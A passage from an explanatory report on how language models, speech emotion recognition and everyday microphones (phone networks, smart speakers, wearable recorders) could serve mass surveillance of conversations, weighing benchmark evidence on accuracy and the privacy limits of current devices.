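| Who is having doubts? | How each person's remarks change over several weeks | Tom was joking, or tired |

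Transcription errors matter more for these questions than for finding the subject of a call, because a word attributed to the wrong speaker can make it look as if the person receiving an instruction gave it.

### How well do the models read?

Results from the GPT-3 era are now mainly of historical interest. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested how well 59 low-cost models could classify short posts about academic research as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a statement about procedure. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, correctly classified 79.6 percent of a set of 500 posts. The ten best models scored between 97 and 99.8 percent on a set of 1,000, half of which Haman had selected because GPT-3.5 got them wrong.

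Those scores are flattering because the posts were artificial and Haman kept only the ones on which three leading models agreed, using their shared answer as the correct one. He checked the labels himself, but this selection removed borderline posts before the test. Two of the three labelling models were also larger models from the same families as Google and OpenAI models that finished in the top five.

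Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used real political texts without assuming that any reader was right. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about gun control, and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers and 13 language models answered separately, following the same written definitions. A group of 165 paid online workers did the same for smaller samples.

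The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance is important when what someone is looking for is rare, as it usually is in surveillance. Suppose two people each flag 10 of 100 calls as suspicious, but only 4 of those calls are the same. They disagree about 12 calls, so they agree on 88 percent, even though they agree on only a quarter of the 16 calls that at least one of them flagged. Chance alone would produce disagreement on about 18 percent, so alpha is 1 − 12/18, or about 0.33.

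On the seven questions where people agreed more, the average alpha between humans was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the humans. On the other seven, the average between humans was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models agreed with the researchers more than the online workers did.

A model can therefore replace a careful but untrained reader on many such questions. A trained team would probably do better than the three researchers, who had not practised together or discussed hard cases. The models tested came out between May 2024 and April 2026, so the newest models may also do better.

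Human agreement depended heavily on the question. The human alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. The researchers rewrote the definition for a question about an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer rules on what to include and exclude. Human agreement then rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached similar levels, although two of the weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions. An agency is likely to get more consistent results by asking who plans to be at the fountain on Saturday than by asking who is disloyal.

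Trained classifiers still have some advantages. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the methods in 24 published papers with a ready-made model called Jev, without training it on the papers' examples. The trained classifiers beat Jev on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most language models matched or beat a trained classifier at identifying sentiment, but trained classifiers beat most language models at identifying genre and topic.

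If an agency asks the same question about every call for years, it may be worth collecting labels and training a classifier. A language model is more useful for a new question. It can also label the examples that a classifier needs. Haman cites a 2024 study in which classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels did about as well as those trained on human ones. This removes much of the labour that used to limit classifiers, but the classifier may also learn the language model's mistakes.

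None of these tests used private conversations. People explain more when addressing an audience in speeches and posts than when talking to friends on the phone. Some of the research Haman reviews suggests that models do worse on material closer to ordinary talk. In one 2026 study of excerpts from ethnographic research, models were far too inaccurate to rely on, even for features on which human readers strongly agreed. Another study found that models' errors in labelling interviews varied with the interviewees' characteristics. The tests also didn't measure whether a model can work out from hundreds of calls who leads a group or who confides in whom. The evidence is weakest for this ability, though it is probably the one an agency would find most valuable.

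### Three early warnings

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues imagined a user asking a model to flag any text that criticised the government, and the model complying. They argued that a model could learn to classify text accurately from only a few examples, which would make it cheaper to identify political dissent on a large scale. They called this an anticipated risk and said its likelihood needed further study.

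They were right about the technique, and even a little cautious, because current models often need no examples. It is harder to assess how well models identify dissent. Criticism of a named policy is fairly easy to define, but "dissent" can cover anything from a joke to a plan for a strike, and the tests suggest models are no more consistent than people when a category is vague.

In *Will ChatGPT Revolutionize Surveillance?* (April 2023), Stanley describes asking ChatGPT to rate how suspicious each statement in a list was, from 1 to 10. ChatGPT added some sensible caveats and then produced the ratings. It also rated published letters to a newspaper by how positive they were about Snowden, and Stanley found the results quite accurate.

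Some of the innocent statements scored as highly suspicious. One was a real tweet from 2012 by Leigh Van Bryan, a British man who wrote that he was going to "destroy" America, meaning party there. US border officers had made the same mistake. They held him and a friend for 12 hours, searched their suitcases for shovels because he had also joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe, and refused them entry.

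Stanley expected models to misread sarcasm and metaphor because they lack a mental model of the world. His evidence on sarcasm is out of date. Haman's 59 models recognised an average of only 52 percent of sarcastic posts, compared with at least 93 percent for every other category, but the best models recognised almost all the sarcastic ones. An agency that chooses a small model to save money or to keep recordings on its own computers could still have the problem. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary computer, recognised only 4 percent of the posts in the harder set. Sarcasm in speech is also harder to recognise, because a transcript usually loses the tone of voice that gives it away.

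Stanley also argued, more convincingly, that a language model might make just as many mistakes as a keyword search, only more sophisticated ones, and that reviewers might take them more seriously. For example, a keyword scanner ignores "fertilizer" and "truck", but a language model may connect them because people have made truck bombs from fertilizer. The model may then flag farmers whom the keyword search would have ignored, even if it clears some people whom the search would flag. The accuracy tests don't settle whether Stanley is right, since they mostly measure how well a model categorizes text, not how well it identifies dangerous people.

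Stanley also predicted that all kinds of institutions would try the technology. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Apparently a Great Surveillance Tool* soon relayed a Forbes report that the surveillance company Social Links was using ChatGPT to analyse sentiment on social media.

A third warning, from a 2023 essay, was that existing censorship is often crude and easy to evade, and language models could make it far more sophisticated. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites the essay and takes up its argument. In the essay, GPT-4 played a tsarist censor reviewing passages from *What Is to Be Done?*, an 1863 novel that inspired Lenin and that the real censors had let through. GPT-4 passed a passage about the protagonist's struggles but flagged one about a seamstresses' commune as potentially subversive.

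A test on a few passages from a famous novel shows very little about accuracy, especially since GPT-4 may have learned the book's reputation in training. According to the essay, such a simple instruction would probably flag far too much. Its better point is that a censor doesn't need accuracy. Old regimes could not read everything, so they relied on fear and on uncertainty about where the limits lay. If a model blocks many harmless messages, people complain and learn to stay further from the limits, which may suit the regime. Accuracy matters more to a detective, who needs to find the right person.

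### What the transcript leaves out

If Nadia and Tom agree in person to call the protest "Grandma's birthday", their phone call contains nothing unusual. A model with access to other calls might notice that Grandma's birthday comes up every month, but it might also flag a family that celebrates several grandmothers' birthdays. Private codes can hide real plans or make harmless messages look dangerous, as with Van Bryan's tweet.

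More often the context is missing. "Same as last month" refers to something that both speakers remember and the agency may never have recorded. In the political texts that Nakamura and colleagues studied, the models did much worse where people disagreed. On the easier group of questions, the models matched a human reader about 89 percent of the time when two other humans agreed, and 66 percent when those two disagreed. The researchers suggest running several models and sending a person the texts on which the models disagree.

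This is useful, but it can't catch mistakes that the models share. One of Haman's posts was sarcastic praise for a study in which mindfulness before exams raised scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm, and the other 48 took the praise as genuine.

Language models also invent answers. A model asked "Who is organising this?" may name Jo based on one passed-on message, because the question implies that there is an organiser. OpenAI's method of requiring a quotation for each finding, described earlier, would expose invented quotations but not real ones that the model misinterprets. For example, Jo did want people to leave their phones at home, but would have said the same before a hike intended as a break from screens.

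Anyone who learns the words on a keyword list can avoid them. A language model doesn't rely on such a list, so a group trying to evade it has to consistently disguise what its calls mean. One careless member can reveal that meaning, and adopting a new code doesn't disguise calls already in the archive. People with serious secrets have the strongest reason to take this trouble, or to stop using the phone. Friends going to a lawful protest are less likely to bother, so a system meant to find dangerous conspiracies may work best on people like them.

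## Can software tell what a speaker feels?

An agency that can find conversations about a subject may also want to know how the speakers feel about it. Suppose a driver sees soldiers stopping cars ahead and says "great, another checkpoint". Software could try to judge the driver's attitude to checkpoints, emotion at that moment, or what the driver means to do next. These tasks rely on different evidence, and software can be good at one and poor at another, though people often treat them as a single task.

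| Task | Question | Main evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Is the driver against the checkpoint? | The words and what they refer to | The driver's honest opinion |
| Emotion | Is the driver angry? | The words and the sound of the voice | What the driver feels at that moment |
| Intention | Will the driver turn back, complain or attack it? | Stated plans and past behaviour | What the driver does later |

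### Scoring the words

The simplest sentiment analysis uses a list of words with scores. If the list gives "great" three points and does not include "another" or "checkpoint", the sentence scores plus three, which suggests that the driver is pleased. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists often use, instead counts how many words belong to categories such as positive emotion, sadness or fatigue. Anyone can see which words produced a result, but both methods mostly ignore context.

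A trained classifier may recognise the driver's complaint if its labelled examples included similar ones. A language model was probably trained on many ironic sentences that begin "great, another", and it can answer a narrower question, such as whether the speaker resents the soldiers or only the delay. But the words alone don't show whether the speaker is being ironic, because someone who sells tea to waiting drivers could say the same thing and mean it.

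### Measuring the voice

Tone of voice might distinguish the tea seller from the driver. Older speech emotion recognition software measures acoustic features such as pitch, loudness and rhythm, and a classifier learns which values go with which emotion. Some features are better at showing how worked up a person is than why, since people tend to speak louder and higher both when they are furious and when they are delighted.

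Newer systems start from neural networks such as HuBERT and WavLM, which have learned general patterns of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. Developers add a small classifier and train it on recordings with emotion labels. These networks also capture some of the words, so it can be hard to tell whether a system has detected anger from the speaker's tone of voice or from what was said.

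Audio language models take in a recording directly, along with a written question about it. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small ones on 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. Without extra training, both did worse than purpose-trained classifiers on all 30 collections that allowed a comparison. For one model, scores on 11 of the collections differed by more than 20 points between the best and worst wording of the question, so two analysts who worded it differently could get quite different emotions from the same recordings.

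### Podcasts instead of actors

Twenty-eight of those 35 collections used actors, many of whom read fixed sentences. Actors tend to exaggerate, which makes their emotions easier to recognise. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, describe a ten-year effort to collect more natural speech. They cut 409 hours of podcast speech into about 268,000 short clips, and at least five listeners labelled each one. The listeners chose the main emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral, or supplied their own label.

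The listeners often disagreed. For 18 percent of the clips, no emotion won the vote. Overall agreement was 0.41 on kappa, which corrects for chance much like Krippendorff's alpha. Acted speech is also hard to label. *Style Amnesia* (2025) cites an alpha of 0.42 for a well-known acted collection, and listeners who heard the same clip twice gave it the same label only about 70 percent of the time.

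In 2025, 93 teams took part in a competition based on the podcast clips, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025). The test had equal numbers of clips for the eight emotions, so random guessing would get 12.5 percent right. The winning system, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), got 43.2 percent right. It combined 14 models, 12 of which used an automatic transcript as well as the sound. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) beat more than 95 percent of the submissions with a single model whose average F1 score across the emotions was just above 0.4.

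On the final version of that test set, kappa between listeners was 0.51. The winner's accuracy can be put on a similar scale by subtracting what guessing would achieve:

(0.432 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.35.

Even this result slightly overstates the software's ability, because the software had to match the listeners' most common choice, which is easier than matching one particular listener's.

The clips were also easier than everyday talk. Software had removed noisy recordings, music and overlapping voices, and had searched for emotional passages. Busso and colleagues made a second test set without that search, labelling every usable clip from 117 podcasts. Kappa fell to 0.29, and a standard program based on WavLM got only 28 percent of the clips right. A program that answered "neutral" every time would have been right on about 58 percent of the clips with one of the eight labels. The comparison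 is somewhat unfair to the WavLM program, whose training put extra weight on difficult clips. But most intercepted conversation is probably neutral too, and an agency looking for the exceptions would have to accept many mistakes.

Telephone speech brings further problems. In *Switchboard-Affect*, Romana, Narain and colleagues (2025) had listeners label emotions in ordinary phone conversations. Existing systems recognized some emotions much better than others and were especially poor at anger, which is probably the emotion police and governments would most like to detect. Kawaoto, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for anger in customer-service calls and found that models trained on acted speech performed noticeably worse on natural speech.

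There is less evidence on distant microphones. For *WHiSER*, Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2024) labelled emotions in the recordings that President Richard Nixon secretly made in the White House. The sound is distant and noisy, much like what a hidden recorder or a street sensor for detecting distress would pick up. The researchers name security and defence among the uses of emotion recognition, but warn that it often performs worse in realistic conditions.

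### When the tone contradicts the words

If the driver says "great, another checkpoint" in a flat, weary voice, the words suggest pleasure but the tone suggests the opposite. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 378 such clips in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*. In one, an employee says "I love it. Another spreadsheet." in a gloomy voice. A language model wrote the scenarios, a speech synthesiser produced the voices, and 12 people removed any clip whose tone did not clearly convey the intended emotion.

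Guessing among seven emotions would get 14 percent right. A classifier based on HuBERT got 32.9 percent, compared with 80.1 percent on a collection of acted speech. Peng and colleagues' own system, which processes sound and meaning separately before combining them, got 59.4 percent.

Most of HuBERT's fall from 80 to 33 percent may have come from the change of recordings rather than the conflict between tone and words, because it also got only 34.4 percent right on another unfamiliar collection where nobody had deliberately set the two against each other. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model, are better evidence of the conflict's effect, because the model got 70.6 percent right on that other collection but 34.7 percent on the conflicting clips.

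*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) shows how strongly words can outweigh tone of voice in an audio language model's output. Its test included the same sentences spoken in seven styles. One model labelled "Go to hell!" as angry every time, even when the speaker was whispering or laughing. Overall, that model identified the right tone in 22.6 percent of clips and another in 19.7 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for random guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni did much better, at 53.7 percent.

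In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on recordings of sarcastic speech. It identified the speaker's emotion in 36.9 percent of cases from the sound alone and 42.6 percent when it also had a transcript. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 39 percent. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, Gemini got 15.7 percent right, barely above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may recognize tone better.

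A model that relies on words may still interpret the driver correctly, because "great, another checkpoint" is a familiar form of complaint. But it would ignore the tea seller's cheerful voice and so make the opposite mistake.

### Sounding angry and being angry

Even if software matched the emotion labels on recordings perfectly, that would not show it can detect feelings, because the labels don't measure what the speaker felt. They usually record what listeners thought they heard in natural recordings and what the actor was trying to convey in acted ones. Someone who sounds angry to five listeners may be hard of hearing and speaking loudly.

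Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known critic of the idea that emotions have reliable outward signs. She argues that people express the same emotion differently depending on the situation, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. A person may scowl in anger or in concentration, and may also be angry without scowling. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), which Barrett co-wrote, found that even trained actors did not use one standard face for each emotion. Doubt about whether outward signs reliably show emotion is also part of the background to the European Union's ban on some emotion inference.

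Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, trace much of the confusion to researchers who treat expressions as direct readouts of feeling. How people produce an expression, how accurately others infer the feeling behind it, and how others react to its appearance are separate questions. A benchmark built on listeners' labels mostly measures how voices sound to listeners, so it can't support a vendor's claim to detect hidden anger, which is a claim about accuracy.

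Some emotions may have no distinctive expression for software to detect. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples, and argues that an emotion has an outward sign only if showing it to others was, on balance, useful in our evolutionary past. People can also hide what they feel. For example, drivers talking to an armed soldier have good reason to sound friendly whatever they feel.

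Most of this research is about faces, so it applies to voices only by analogy. Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*. They collected 12,285 short smartphone recordings from 934 young adults in the United States, who also reported how they felt at the time. They trained models on some participants and tested them on others.

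The predictions were better than chance but weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match in ranking, the correlation with people's own reports was 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal (how energetic they felt) and 0.24 for sadness. Most of the information came from the words:

| What the model used | Contentment | Arousal | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, processed by a language model | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
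| LIWC word counts | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Sound, processed by a neural network | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Acoustic features such as pitch and loudness | 0.15 | 0.11 | No usable prediction |

The neural network that processed the sound probably also picked up some of the words. When the researchers hid explicit emotion words such as "happy", the predictions from text became only slightly worse, so the models did not rely only on people naming their mood. But the participants had agreed to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings, and a phone call about what to buy for dinner would reveal less.

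These results weaken the strongest version of Barrett's objection, since speech carries some information about feeling. They give much less support to the idea that software can detect emotion in the voice itself, because measures of pitch and loudness contributed little. Koch and colleagues suggest that different phones and recording distances may have distorted these measures. An agency using many kinds of microphone would have the same problem.

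### Weak signals in large numbers

Defenders of emotion recognition can reply that a weak signal is still useful in aggregate. It is less useful for judging one person, as a simplified calculation shows. It uses Koch and colleagues' best correlation, 0.37, with bell curves for both the software's scores and people's true contentment. If an agency picked out the tenth of speakers with the lowest scores, only about a quarter of them would really be among the least contented tenth. The software would still help, because picking at random would be right about only a tenth.

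Now suppose a price rise lowers the whole population's contentment by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. The software's average score falls by only 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.074 standard deviations. If the agency compares separate samples of n people from before and after, the typical random error in the difference is

√(2/n).

With 100 people in each sample, the error is 0.14, which hides the change. With 10,000, the error falls to 0.014, and the change is about five times the error. A system that is nearly useless for judging one caller's mood could therefore still detect a change in the national mood.

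Averaging removes only random errors. If people in one region have a dialect that lowers their scores by the same 0.074, the region will appear less contented than its neighbour even if the two are equally contented. Adding more recordings makes the false difference look more certain. Following one region over time avoids this error, but an election or a flu outbreak can shift the scores by changing what people talk about, without changing how they feel.

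Differences of this kind are likely. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded people's facial reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average reaction to a video predicted the average reported feeling very well, which supports the argument for aggregates. However, individuals varied a great deal. Many expressions were also subtler in Japan, so software adjusted to American faces might underestimate Japanese emotions. For voices, Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025) found in *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* that a good overall score can hide poor performance on particular speakers or on one gender. Language matters too. When one of Zhang and colleagues' models was asked to transcribe the speech first, its results improved on six of the seven natural collections, but not on the one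 in Urdu.

Software may judge a person's mood better when an agency has many recordings of them. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* found that most of the links between speech and mood were changes within one student over time. Tracking such changes means that someone who always talks loudly is compared only with themselves. But the study's results do not fully agree with those of Koch and colleagues. Sound mattered more than words for whether students felt good or bad, and the study found no reliable link with arousal, one of the states that Koch and colleagues predicted best. Until researchers can explain such differences, an agency has little basis for trusting a mood score for any one person.

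### Attitude to a government

A government that monitors political talk has more use for speakers' opinions than for their moods. A caller may sound miserable because of a divorce, and people planning a protest may be cheerful. If officials know who blames the government, and for what, they can pick out people to investigate and see which policies are unpopular.

Attitude towards a named subject is also easier to detect, because the evidence is mostly in the words and survives in a transcript. But ordinary sentiment analysis would score "I'm delighted the minister resigned" as positive, although the speaker seems to dislike the minister. An analyst can instead ask a language model for the speaker's view of the minister, allow "no view expressed" as an answer, and require a supporting quotation. A reviewer can then check the answer against the quotation, which is much easier than checking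 a claim that someone's voice contained 60 percent contempt.

Human readers also agree more on questions of this sort. In Nakamura and colleagues' test, readers agreed far more on whether a text attacked an opponent than on whether its rhetoric was emotive. But on the phone, a speaker may complain only about "them", repeat someone else's opinion, or praise the government because somebody might be listening. Opinions usually last longer than moods, though, and people return to them. An agency that learns little from one ambiguous remark about checkpoints can get a fairly clear idea of the driver's opinion from twenty remarks over a year, even if the software misreads several.

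Intention is harder to detect than attitude or emotion. Pera and Aiello's classifiers can find people who say they intend to act, but many people never do what they say, and those with dangerous plans have reason to keep quiet about them. If the driver mutters "I'll burn that thing down", software can correctly label the remark as a threat, but the driver almost certainly doesn't intend to carry it out. To learn which threats are serious, the software would need many examples of such remarks matched with what the speakers later did. Attacks are rare, so very few of those examples would involve one.

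## Whose microphones could supply the audio?

Many people spend the day within range of several microphones. A microphone is useful for monitoring only if it is on, the sound or a transcript leaves the device, and someone other than the speaker can access it.

| Source | When it captures speech | Where software processes it | Who holds the result | What would have to change for mass monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
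| Telephone networks | Throughout a call | On the carrier's equipment, which normally passes the sound on | Nobody, unless someone intercepts the call | Carriers copy every call, not just chosen ones |
| Phones and apps | When a user or an app turns the microphone on | On the phone or the app maker's servers | The user or the app maker | An app or the operating system records in secret |
| Smart speakers | After a wake word, or a sound mistaken for one | On the device, then on the maker's servers | The maker, unless the owner opts out of storage | An update removes the need for a wake word |
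| Meeting assistants | From the start of a meeting to the end | Usually on the vendor's servers | The vendor and its customer | Someone searches across customers' transcripts |
| Wearable recorders | All day, on a schedule or at the press of a button | On a phone and on servers | The wearer, and in some cases the maker | The maker shares transcripts, or starts keeping them |
| Cars | During calls and voice commands, and sometimes all conversation | In the car and on servers | The carmaker or its supplier | The cabin microphone stays on |
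| Police body cameras | After an officer starts recording | In the police evidence store | The police, often on a vendor's servers | The police transcribe and search the whole archive |
| Street sensors | After a sound such as a gunshot | On the sensor, then on the vendor's servers | The vendor and the police | New software reports or transcribes speech |

### Calls and meetings

Telephone networks already carry the conversations an agency would want to monitor, and American carriers must be able to intercept a call when a court orders it. Copying every call would require more equipment and, in most democracies, a change in the law, though some governments do intercept calls in bulk. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt calls from one handset to the other, so a carrier that copied those calls would get only scrambled data.

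Meeting assistants would need the least change. They join a video meeting or run on someone's laptop, and transcribe everything. Each person usually has a microphone close by, and the meeting service often receives each participant's sound separately, along with an account name, which avoids most of the trouble of working out who is speaking. The vendor then stores the text in searchable form, so the remaining obstacles to monitoring are contracts, privacy promises and the law. However, the conversations are mostly about work, and the participants often know that software is transcribing them.

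### Do phones listen in order to target advertising?

Many people have talked about a product, seen an advertisement for it soon afterwards, and concluded that their phone was listening. A phone could do this, and spyware has turned the phones of chosen targets into listening devices. But the popular belief is that ordinary apps listen to everyone.

For three days in 2019, the security company Wandera played pet-food advertisements for half an hour a day to an iPhone and an Android phone with popular apps open. It kept identical phones in a silent room for comparison. No pet-food advertisements appeared on the phones afterwards, and the phones sent far less data than a voice assistant does in use. In 2018, researchers at Northeastern University examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found none that secretly recorded sound, although some sent images or video of the screen to other companies.

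These tests make constant recording by popular apps unlikely, but they can't rule out an app that records only in particular circumstances. Tests that look for audio leaving the phone would also miss an app that transcribed speech first and sent only the text. Four hours of speech, compressed at 24 kilobits a second, takes up

24,000 × 14,400 / 8 = 43 million bytes.

At 8,000 words an hour and six bytes a word, a transcript of the same speech is about 190,000 bytes, less than a two-hundredth the size of the audio. Phones can now do the transcription themselves, so a lack of heavy data traffic is weaker evidence against secret listening than it was in 2019. But iPhones and Android phones now show a coloured mark when an app uses the microphone, so an app that listened secretly would also have to get around the operating system.

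The best-known evidence for the belief was a sales pitch by Cox Media Group, an American media company. In slides that came to light in 2024, Cox offered advertisers a service called "Active Listening". The slides, quoted in Willison (2026), claimed that smart devices capture "real-time intent data by listening to our conversations". Cox told small businesses that the service would show them exactly when someone nearby was looking to buy what they sold, according to MediaPost's *Cox Falsely Claimed To Target Ads Based On Conversations, FTC Charges*.

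In May 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) announced that Cox and two smaller firms would pay $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived their customers. Quartz (2026) reported that Cox's share was $880,000. The settlement became final in August. The FTC found that the service used no voice data. The firms bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. According to the FTC statement quoted by Pixel Envy, they also didn't place advertisements accurately in the areas their customers had chosen.

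Willison suspects that the sales team invented an impressive name for ordinary ad targeting and then got carried away with the metaphor. The slides show only that Cox claimed to listen. The settlement removes the most-cited evidence that a company did listen, though it doesn't prove that no other company does. It also suggests that listening was either hard to arrange or not worth the trouble, since a company eager to sell it resold email lists instead. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports that the FTC said the service would have been illegal even if it had worked.

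Advertisers have easier ways than eavesdropping to show people advertisements for things they have just talked about. Someone who talks about a product has often searched for it too, or visited a shop that sells it. People also see so many advertisements that some will match a recent conversation by chance.

### Wake words and accidental recordings

A smart speaker's microphone is always on, but the speaker normally sends sound to its maker only after someone says a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". The device keeps a short stretch of sound in memory and constantly overwrites it. A small program estimates the probability that the latest sound contains the wake word. When the estimate passes a threshold, the device lights up and streams what follows to the company's servers. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes a second check that some companies run on their servers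 to catch false alarms. If this check doesn't find the wake word, the company can end the recording, but it has already received some of the sound.

Lowering a wake-word detector's threshold means users have to repeat themselves less often, but it also makes the device more likely to record people who weren't addressing it. Even a very accurate detector makes mistakes because it runs constantly. If it makes ten decisions a second, or 864,000 a day, a false activation once in every 45,000 decisions would cause about 19 accidental recordings a day.

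In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) counted real accidental activations of smart speakers. They put speakers with Amazon's, Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's voice assistants in a soundproofed cabinet and played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. To detect activations, they filmed the speakers' lights, logged their network traffic and checked the recordings that Amazon and Google had listed in the users' accounts. They counted an activation as accidental if the subtitles for that moment did not contain the wake word.

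Smart speakers activated by accident up to 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times for every 10,000 words. Most activations were short, but on some devices a tenth of them lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a few private sentences. The same passage often failed to trigger the speaker again, so owners would struggle to learn which words to avoid. The researchers found no evidence of secret wake words.

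Northeastern University's *When Speakers Are All Ears* reported preliminary averages of 1.5 to 19 accidental activations per smart speaker per day, and found no evidence of constant recording. Even if each of the 19 activations lasted ten seconds, the speaker would record only about three minutes in 24 hours of television. A million such speakers would record about 53,000 hours of sound a day, but in random scraps of little use for following anyone's conversations.

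*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* deliberately looked for false triggers. The researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to find phrases of one to three words that sounded like a wake word, measuring similarity by how many speech sounds they would have to add, remove or replace. For example, changing three sounds turns "Montana" into "Cortana", the wake word for Microsoft's assistant. They then had a speech synthesiser read the phrases aloud, and found accidental triggers for every speaker they tested. Both studies date from 2020, and companies have updated their detectors since, so current rates may be quite different.

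Owners of some Echo speakers could once have the device process what they said after the wake word without sending the recording to Amazon, but Amazon withdrew this option on 28 March 2025. It had existed on only three models, and only in the United States with the language set to English, as BGR noted. Amazon explained that its new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its servers, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Owners can still tell Amazon not to save recordings, but The Conversation (2025) reported that doing so turns off personalisation.

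The change affected requests that follow a wake word and audio that an Echo speaker picks up after wrongly detecting one. It did not make the speakers send everything people say at home. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* states that the microphone-off button cuts power to the microphones.

To use smart speakers for mass monitoring, a maker would have to send out an update that removed the need for a wake word. Dubois and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a fault made Google's Home Mini send sound to Google continuously. Researchers who watch network traffic could probably detect such an update, unless the speaker transcribed speech on the device and sent only text.

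### Recorders that people wear

Wearable recorders don't need a wake word, and people carry them outside the home. Plaud sells a card-sized recorder that attaches to a phone and a small one worn as a pin, pendant or wristband, both from $159. *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Plaud has more than two million users and projects sales of $500 million for 2026. At $159 each, that would be about three million devices, or fewer if subscriptions bring in part of the money. In August, Plaud announced earbuds for recording meetings and calls (Bonifacic, 2026, *Plaud made earbuds for people who want to record every meeting*).

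Larger companies have followed. Meta bought Limitless, which made a recording pendant, and Amazon bought a start-up called Bee in 2025. In October 2026 Amazon released the Bee Frontier, a wristband that transcribes conversations and also clips to clothes. It costs $75, according to *Bee Here Now* (Siegler, 2026), and its battery lasts up to 21 days, according to *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (Rao, 2026). Amazon also announced a version that attaches to the back of a phone.

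Bee discards audio once it has processed it but keeps the transcript, according to support pages described in BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*. Only the user can read the transcripts unless the user shares them, according to the same pages, and Amazon adds that users can delete them at any time. Without the audio, nobody can later analyse the voices or check the exact words, but an agency would mainly want to search the text. Bee also tracks how its owner seems to feel and any "shifts in your relationships", which an agency might otherwise have to infer for itself.

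Apple's Siri Recap, which reached developers in a test version on 3 November 2026, keeps much less. It summarises conversations throughout the day on the newest Apple Watches, if the wearer turns it on. The steps are as follows, according to Snell (2026), in *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, and Apple's own documentation:

1. A small model on the watch judges whether the wearer is taking part in a conversation.
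2. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to the wearer's iPhone.
3. The iPhone transcribes the sound and condenses the text to less than half its length.
4. Apple's servers turn the condensed text into a summary that does not label the speakers, and return it to the phone.
5. The phone deletes the summary within seven days unless the wearer saves it.

Apple states that nobody, including Apple, can access the sound or read the text on its servers, and that it therefore has no recording to hand over. This would make Siri Recap much harder than Bee to use for mass monitoring, because Apple would have to change the software or an agency would have to get into people's phones one at a time. But the summary on the phone can still reveal what people talked about, and Apple acknowledges that it may include names mentioned in the conversation.

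Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) finds the technical protections well thought out and notes that Apple paid $150,000 to a researcher who found a flaw in its server system. It objects that Siri Recap has "no obvious disclosure to others in the vicinity". Siri Recap notifies only the wearer, whereas Live Rewind, a related feature that displays the last 15 seconds of speech as text, plays a chime that people nearby can hear.

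Bee has the same problem. In *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026), Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, points out that Bee's consent prompt and indicator light reach the wearer, not the people being recorded. Amazon replied that the device shuts off automatically and reminds users to ask permission. *AI’s dystopian invasions of privacy are just beginning*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that draws on interviews with owners of such devices, concludes that they generally seem not to ask.

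A few million wearers is a small share of any large population, but each of them also records other people. If a share p of the population wears recorders, the chance that at least one of n companions has one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

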